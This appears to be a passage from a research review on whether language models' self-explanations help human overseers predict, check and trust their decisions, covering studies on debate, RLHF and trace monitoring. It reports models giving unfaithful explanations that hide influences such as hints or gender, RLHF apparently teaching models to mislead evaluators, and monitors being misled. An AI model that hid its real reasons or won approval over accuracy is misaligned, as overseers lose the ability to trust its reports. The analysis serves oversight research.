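All five predictors in this experiment were language models, and explanations helped some more than others. Qwen3-32B improved by 11.9 percentage points with explanations, but the strongest predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, improved by only 4.8. Without explanations, the models too often predicted that the answer would change when it stayed the same, and explanations reduced that error. Some of the gain therefore comes from correcting a bias that human readers may not share.

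In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then made predictions after also seeing an explanation, either step-by-step reasoning or a post-hoc justification.

Participants' accuracy at predicting the model rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain score of about 5 per cent. If the 700 predictions in each phase are treated as unrelated, the margin of error on that difference is about five points either way. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their data are also consistent with no benefit. Participants' confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants always saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice may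 have contributed to either change.

Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous.

When language models did the predicting in the same study, a stronger model improved by about 15 points on average and a weaker one by about 30. They could also decide that the answer could not be inferred, so some of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the items that people had judged, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Gains measured with models are therefore poor evidence of how much people would learn, although the human study is small and used older explanations and different questions.

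### How far the two positions conflict

To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain score was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. For Gemma 3, the scores were 35.0 and 33.2 per cent. Across the five families, the substitutes produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain from the models' own explanations.

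Most of the predictive value therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, which any source could provide without access to the model's own process. But the models' own explanations kept some advantage in all five families, which counts against the idea that a model's explanation reveals no more about it than anyone else's would.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. In a related case, where the employee had stayed longer and had more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer when they read its own explanation, but none did when they read Claude's.

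Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, but it could have a simpler cause. If training has led GPT-5.2 to weigh time at the company heavily, that tendency could shape both its predictions and its reasons. GPT-5.2 could then write a useful explanation by running again, as Sarkar describes, without using any record of how it reached the first answer. The substitute explanations came from models with other tendencies, so they would predict GPT-5.2's behaviour slightly less well.

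Much of the apparent disagreement also comes from different meanings of "faithful". Sarkar asks whether an explanation reflects the mechanism that produced the answer, while Mayne and colleagues ask whether it reveals criteria that predict other answers. An explanation can predict other answers without reflecting the mechanism, like the rule about districts that concealed a bank's use of nationality. That rule would score well in a prediction test that used only applicants from those districts and their neighbours, but it would mispredict the answers for applicants of the same nationality who live elsewhere. Similarly, a test based on patients' records cannot show that a model defers to professors, because the records contain no professor's opinion.

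## What a self-explanation is worth to a person overseeing a model

Suppose a travel insurer uses a language model to assess claims, and an employee must approve or overturn each decision. The model rejects a claim for a stolen suitcase. It explains that the policy requires a police report within 24 hours and that the claimant waited three days. The employee may have three questions:

- Is the rejection right?
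- Will the model treat other late reports the same way?
- Was the model's reason for rejecting this claim acceptable?

She needs only a supporting argument to answer the first question. She can look up the rule in the policy and the date on the report. If both are as stated, the policy supports the rejection, regardless of how the model reached it.

To answer the second question, she needs an account of how the model reached its decision that is accurate enough to predict its other decisions. If the model rejected this claim because it was reported late, it should accept a similar claim that was reported promptly.

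The third question is the hardest to answer because it requires an account of every important factor in the model's decision. For example, the model might excuse late reports when the claimant has an English name. The rule it cited would then be real and correctly applied, but the employee would not accept the model's reason for enforcing it in this case.

### The sceptical argument

The user studies and the tests on models together suggest an argument against relying on people who read explanations:

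1. People cannot tell fake accounts of a model's reasoning from genuine ones.
2. Models give unfaithful accounts.
3. Therefore, when someone approves an answer after reading the model's explanation, their approval is no evidence that the answer is right.

The first premise is roughly true of explanations that describe the model's process, since a reader cannot see that process. People in the headline survey did rank fake explanations lower, but they could have been reacting to weaker headlines or irrelevant details. The second premise is true of some explanations, since models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. But their explanations also contain information that helps predict what they will do.

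Even if both premises were always true, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises are about how the model reached its answer and the conclusion is about whether the answer is right. An employee who has checked the date on the police report has good evidence for the rejection even if the model's explanation of how it reached its answer is false. A sceptic also needs the premise that people who read explanations approve wrong answers as often as right ones, which experiments can test directly.

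The argument is much stronger if its conclusion is that approval is no evidence that the model's reason was acceptable, because the premises and the conclusion are then about the same thing.

### How much an approval shows

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (acceptance rate for right answers ÷ acceptance rate for wrong answers)

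If people approved right and wrong answers equally often, their approval would be no evidence that an answer is right. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people shown post-hoc justifications accepted 74.0 per cent of right answers and 58.0 per cent of wrong ones, so their approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 74.0/58.0, or 1.28. For a model that is right half the time, approval raises the probability that the answer is right from 50 to 56 per cent. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the probability rises from 95 to 96 per cent.

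The same calculation for the other formats in that experiment gives similar results.

| Shown with the answer | Ratio | Approved answers that are right, if half of all answers are | Approved answers that are right, if 95% of all answers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 52.7% | 95.5% |
| Post-hoc justification | 1.28 | 56.1% | 96.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 1.39 | 58.1% | 96.3% |
| Dual explanation | 1.44 | 59.1% | 96.5% |

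On these figures, approval is very weak evidence. It may be even weaker, since each rate is based on only about 100 judgements. If the judgements are independent of one another, the ratio for justifications could plausibly be anywhere from 1.04 to 1.56.

The last column also assumes that the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers would stay the same if the model were better. People might trust a better model more, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

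Nearly all of the 96 per cent comes from the model's accuracy. Of 1,000 answers from such a model, 50 are wrong. At these acceptance rates, the overseer approves 29 of the 50, or 58 per cent. She catches the other 21 but also rejects 247 right answers, so 92 per cent of the answers she rejects are right.

She would therefore make fewer mistakes by approving everything, and by one standard she should. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. They prefer this to judging reliance by whether the answer turned out to be right, which nobody knows at the time. But someone who approves everything adds nothing to the model's work, and Fok and Weld doubt that a person whom explanations have led into blind trust provides meaningful oversight.

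For an overseer's approval to raise the probability that an answer is right from 95 to 99 per cent, she must be about 5.2 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. She would be if, for example, she approved 90 per cent of right answers and 17 per cent of wrong ones. None of the experiments on explanations comes close to that ratio. It was at least 1.7 for ChatGPT's explanations of law-school admission questions. For explanations of surprising facts without sources, it was 0.94, so approval was slight evidence that the answer was wrong.

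Overseers who read the same persuasive text are likely to make the same mistake, so adding more of them would help less than adding independent judgements. Twelve independent approvals at a ratio of 1.28 would raise a 50 per cent probability to 95 per cent. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about institutions such as hospitals and public agencies. When they use the same system, shared patterns of overreliance can turn one flaw into a widespread failure.

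### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

These ratios are averages over people who could do little to check the answers. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In one of their examples, the explanation highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia article that says where Albert Einstein was born, which settles the question. In another, the answer is that a film review is positive, and the explanation highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review.

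In their view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. The encyclopedia sentence giving Einstein's birthplace would let a person check the model's answer even if the model had guessed. The full list of a large statistical model's weights would be a faithful account of its prediction, but nobody could use it to check whether the prediction was right.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They look for complementary performance, where a person working with an AI does better than either would alone. All five explanations that they class as letting people verify the AI's answer produced it. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people in those experiments did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

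The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. Their table includes two experiments that gave written reasons for answers to questions about long texts, and they classified only one of these explanations as verifiable. That one was interactive, which may justify the difference, but the theory would be more convincing if people who did not know the results had classified the explanations.

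What a person can verify also depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits, and a model claims that one of them has the shortest route. A drawing of that route shows that it exists, but the person needs to see the best routes to the other two exits to check that it is the shortest. Similarly, the insurance employee can more easily check that a rule supports the rejection than that no exception applies.

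In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested when people check an AI's answers. Their theory is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. Across five studies, 731 participants worked on mazes. In the main task, they chose which of four exits was the true one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

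The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were 50 squares across, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a path, but checking a path through a large maze is much less work than solving it. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too.

The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people are able to check the AI's suggestions and choose how much to do so.

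Language models usually explain themselves in words, so the written directions are the more relevant comparison. Their wrong explanations also may not contain an error as obvious as a path through a wall. Still, written reasons did help people with the law-school questions, which they could check from the text alone.

A simple formula shows what an explanation would have to change. If we ignore the cost of rejecting right answers, checking is worthwhile when

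*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* is the share of errors that the check catches, and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through. Suppose a wrongly rejected claim costs the insurer ten hours of work on an appeal, and the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A check that catches every error is then worth up to 30 minutes. Reading a justification that exposes only 42 per cent of errors, as in the exam experiment, is worth less than 13.

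If the model improves until only one decision in 200 is wrong, even the perfect check is worth only three minutes. People therefore have good reason to check less as models improve, even if each remaining error does as much harm as before. An explanation that points to the right page of the policy reduces *c* and may keep checking worthwhile. But *c* could also increase over time. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let language models do their thinking may lose the skills they need to judge the results.

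### Two advisers who disagree

Another way to make checking easier is to have a second model look for flaws. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with advice from a single model. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. In a debate, two copies of a language model with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The single adviser argued for one assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Both formats had a 900-word limit, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story.

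| Judges' accuracy | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, both when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048) and when they could not (p = 0.001). If a judge agreed with 88 per cent of a model's right answers and only 12 per cent of its wrong ones, she would be 7.3 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. If an answer had a 95 per cent chance of being right, her approval would raise that to 99 per cent.

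The single adviser also helped human judges considerably, even though its arguments for wrong answers were deceptive. Its results imply a discrimination of 56 percentage points, compared with 16 for the justifications in the exam experiment. One likely reason is the quotation tool, which let judges rely on the evidence even when they distrusted the adviser. The judges were also probably more careful than ordinary users, because the researchers had trained them and selected 21 of the original 30.

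Khan and colleagues' analysis of judges' mistakes suggests why debate worked better. Judges with a single adviser most often went wrong because they failed to draw out the passages that contradicted the adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote those passages. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. This fits the laboratory study in which people questioned a chatbot about its survival advice and still adopted its errors.

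Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates without questions, judges were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their judgements, and 94 per cent of those judgements were right. An organisation could use judges' confidence to decide which cases need a second look.

But the benefit of debate depends on the conditions. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. Their debaters' only advantage was access to the text, whereas future models may reason in ways that judges cannot follow. In earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) later tested a wider range of tasks, with language models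 as judges. On every task, the judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had been assigned an answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

Dual explanations have some of the same appeal as debate, but a single model writes both sides and neither side answers the other. The debate results therefore support them only indirectly.

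### Training models to win approval

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive. They generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model predicted would appeal most to the judge. With a single adviser, this made judges less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. In debates, more persuasive models made judges more accurate. The judges in these comparisons were language models, so the experiment does not show how much this would affect people.

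Companies put models under similar pressure when training them on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Palod and colleagues speculate that RLHF makes post-hoc justifications overly persuasive, but did not test this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such training. People had a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often.

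That result is disputed. A later review of the experiment's code on the forum LessWrong argued that bugs in the training set-up may explain much of the effect. After correcting the bugs, the review did not find the effect in one experiment.

If the effect is real, it makes an overseer's approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. If training raised acceptance of wrong answers from 58 to 74 per cent and left acceptance of right answers at 74 per cent, the ratio between the two rates would fall to 1. The sceptic's missing premise would then be true, and approval would not be evidence that an answer was right.

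### Predicting the model and judging its reasons

Explanations have some value for the overseer's second question, whether the model will act the same way elsewhere. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations helped other language models predict its answers, but the people in Hong and Roth's experiment gained little or nothing from explanations.

People were worst at predicting GPT-4's answers when a follow-up question reversed an assumption in the original one, such as by asking about a president instead of a king. They were right 36 per cent of the time without an explanation and 40 per cent with one, while guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. One participant noticed that the explanation applied only "if all conditions align" and could not tell what the model would say once a condition changed.

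The insurance employee has the same difficulty. According to the explanation, the model rejects late reports, but she can't tell from this what it would do if the claimant had spent those three days in hospital. She can find out by giving the model that version of the claim. The explanation helps her choose what to test, but the model's answer is better evidence than her prediction.

For the third question, whether the reason was acceptable, a reassuring explanation is worth only as much as the model's tendency to admit bad reasons. Let *r* be the share of cases in which a model with an unacceptable reason states it. If models never admit to a bad reason they did not have, an explanation that mentions none multiplies the odds that there was none by

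1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

The hint tests give a rough idea of *r*. If one decision in ten rests on an unacceptable reason, the overseer starts out 90 per cent sure that any given decision does not. A clean explanation raises this to 97 per cent at the 70 per cent acknowledgement rate of recent open models, but only to 92 per cent at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25 per cent. The small model's reasoning almost never mentioned the influence of ethnicity and gender on its choice of job candidates, so *r* is close to zero in that case and the explanation gives the overseer no useful information.

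Mayne and colleagues provide some reassurance about hidden bias. They found that when models predicted people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made an explanation more likely to mislead every predictor, while changes to race, sex or age did not. They conclude that the failures mostly reflected difficulty in describing how a model weighed relevant facts. But these results are averages, which they acknowledge may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. In the driving dilemma, for example, two models' explanations omitted the role of gender.

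The sceptical argument is therefore strongest where overseers care about the model's motives. Changing the name on the insurance claim and running the model again would test for discrimination better than any explanation. But if an explanation does include an unacceptable reason, the overseer should take it seriously, because the model is unlikely to have invented it.

### Users reading and developers monitoring

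This asymmetry helps developers more than users. A user usually reads one explanation, often just a summary of the reasoning trace, while a developer can have software search the original traces from many thousands of conversations for signs of a bad reason.

If a model's explanations mention a certain bad reason in 25 per cent of the answers that the reason affects, a user who sees one affected answer will probably miss it. A developer who monitors ten affected answers has a 94 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention, provided that the mentions occur independently. The developer can then change the inputs to test whether the reason influenced the model. More monitoring does not help if the explanations never mention the reason.

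Software that reads traces can also be misled. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, language-model judges with a single adviser were right only 54 per cent of the time, far less often than the human judges. Checking a trace for specific warning signs is easier than deciding which answer is right, but a monitor that assesses whether the reasoning seems sound may be misled as easily as those judges.

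The results from ordinary questions also do not show what would happen if a model had an incentive to hide its reasoning, which Mayne and colleagues describe as an important open question. They wrote in 2026 that developers still had few ways to test whether explanations are faithful, so safety methods that monitor a model's reasoning lack a firm empirical basis.
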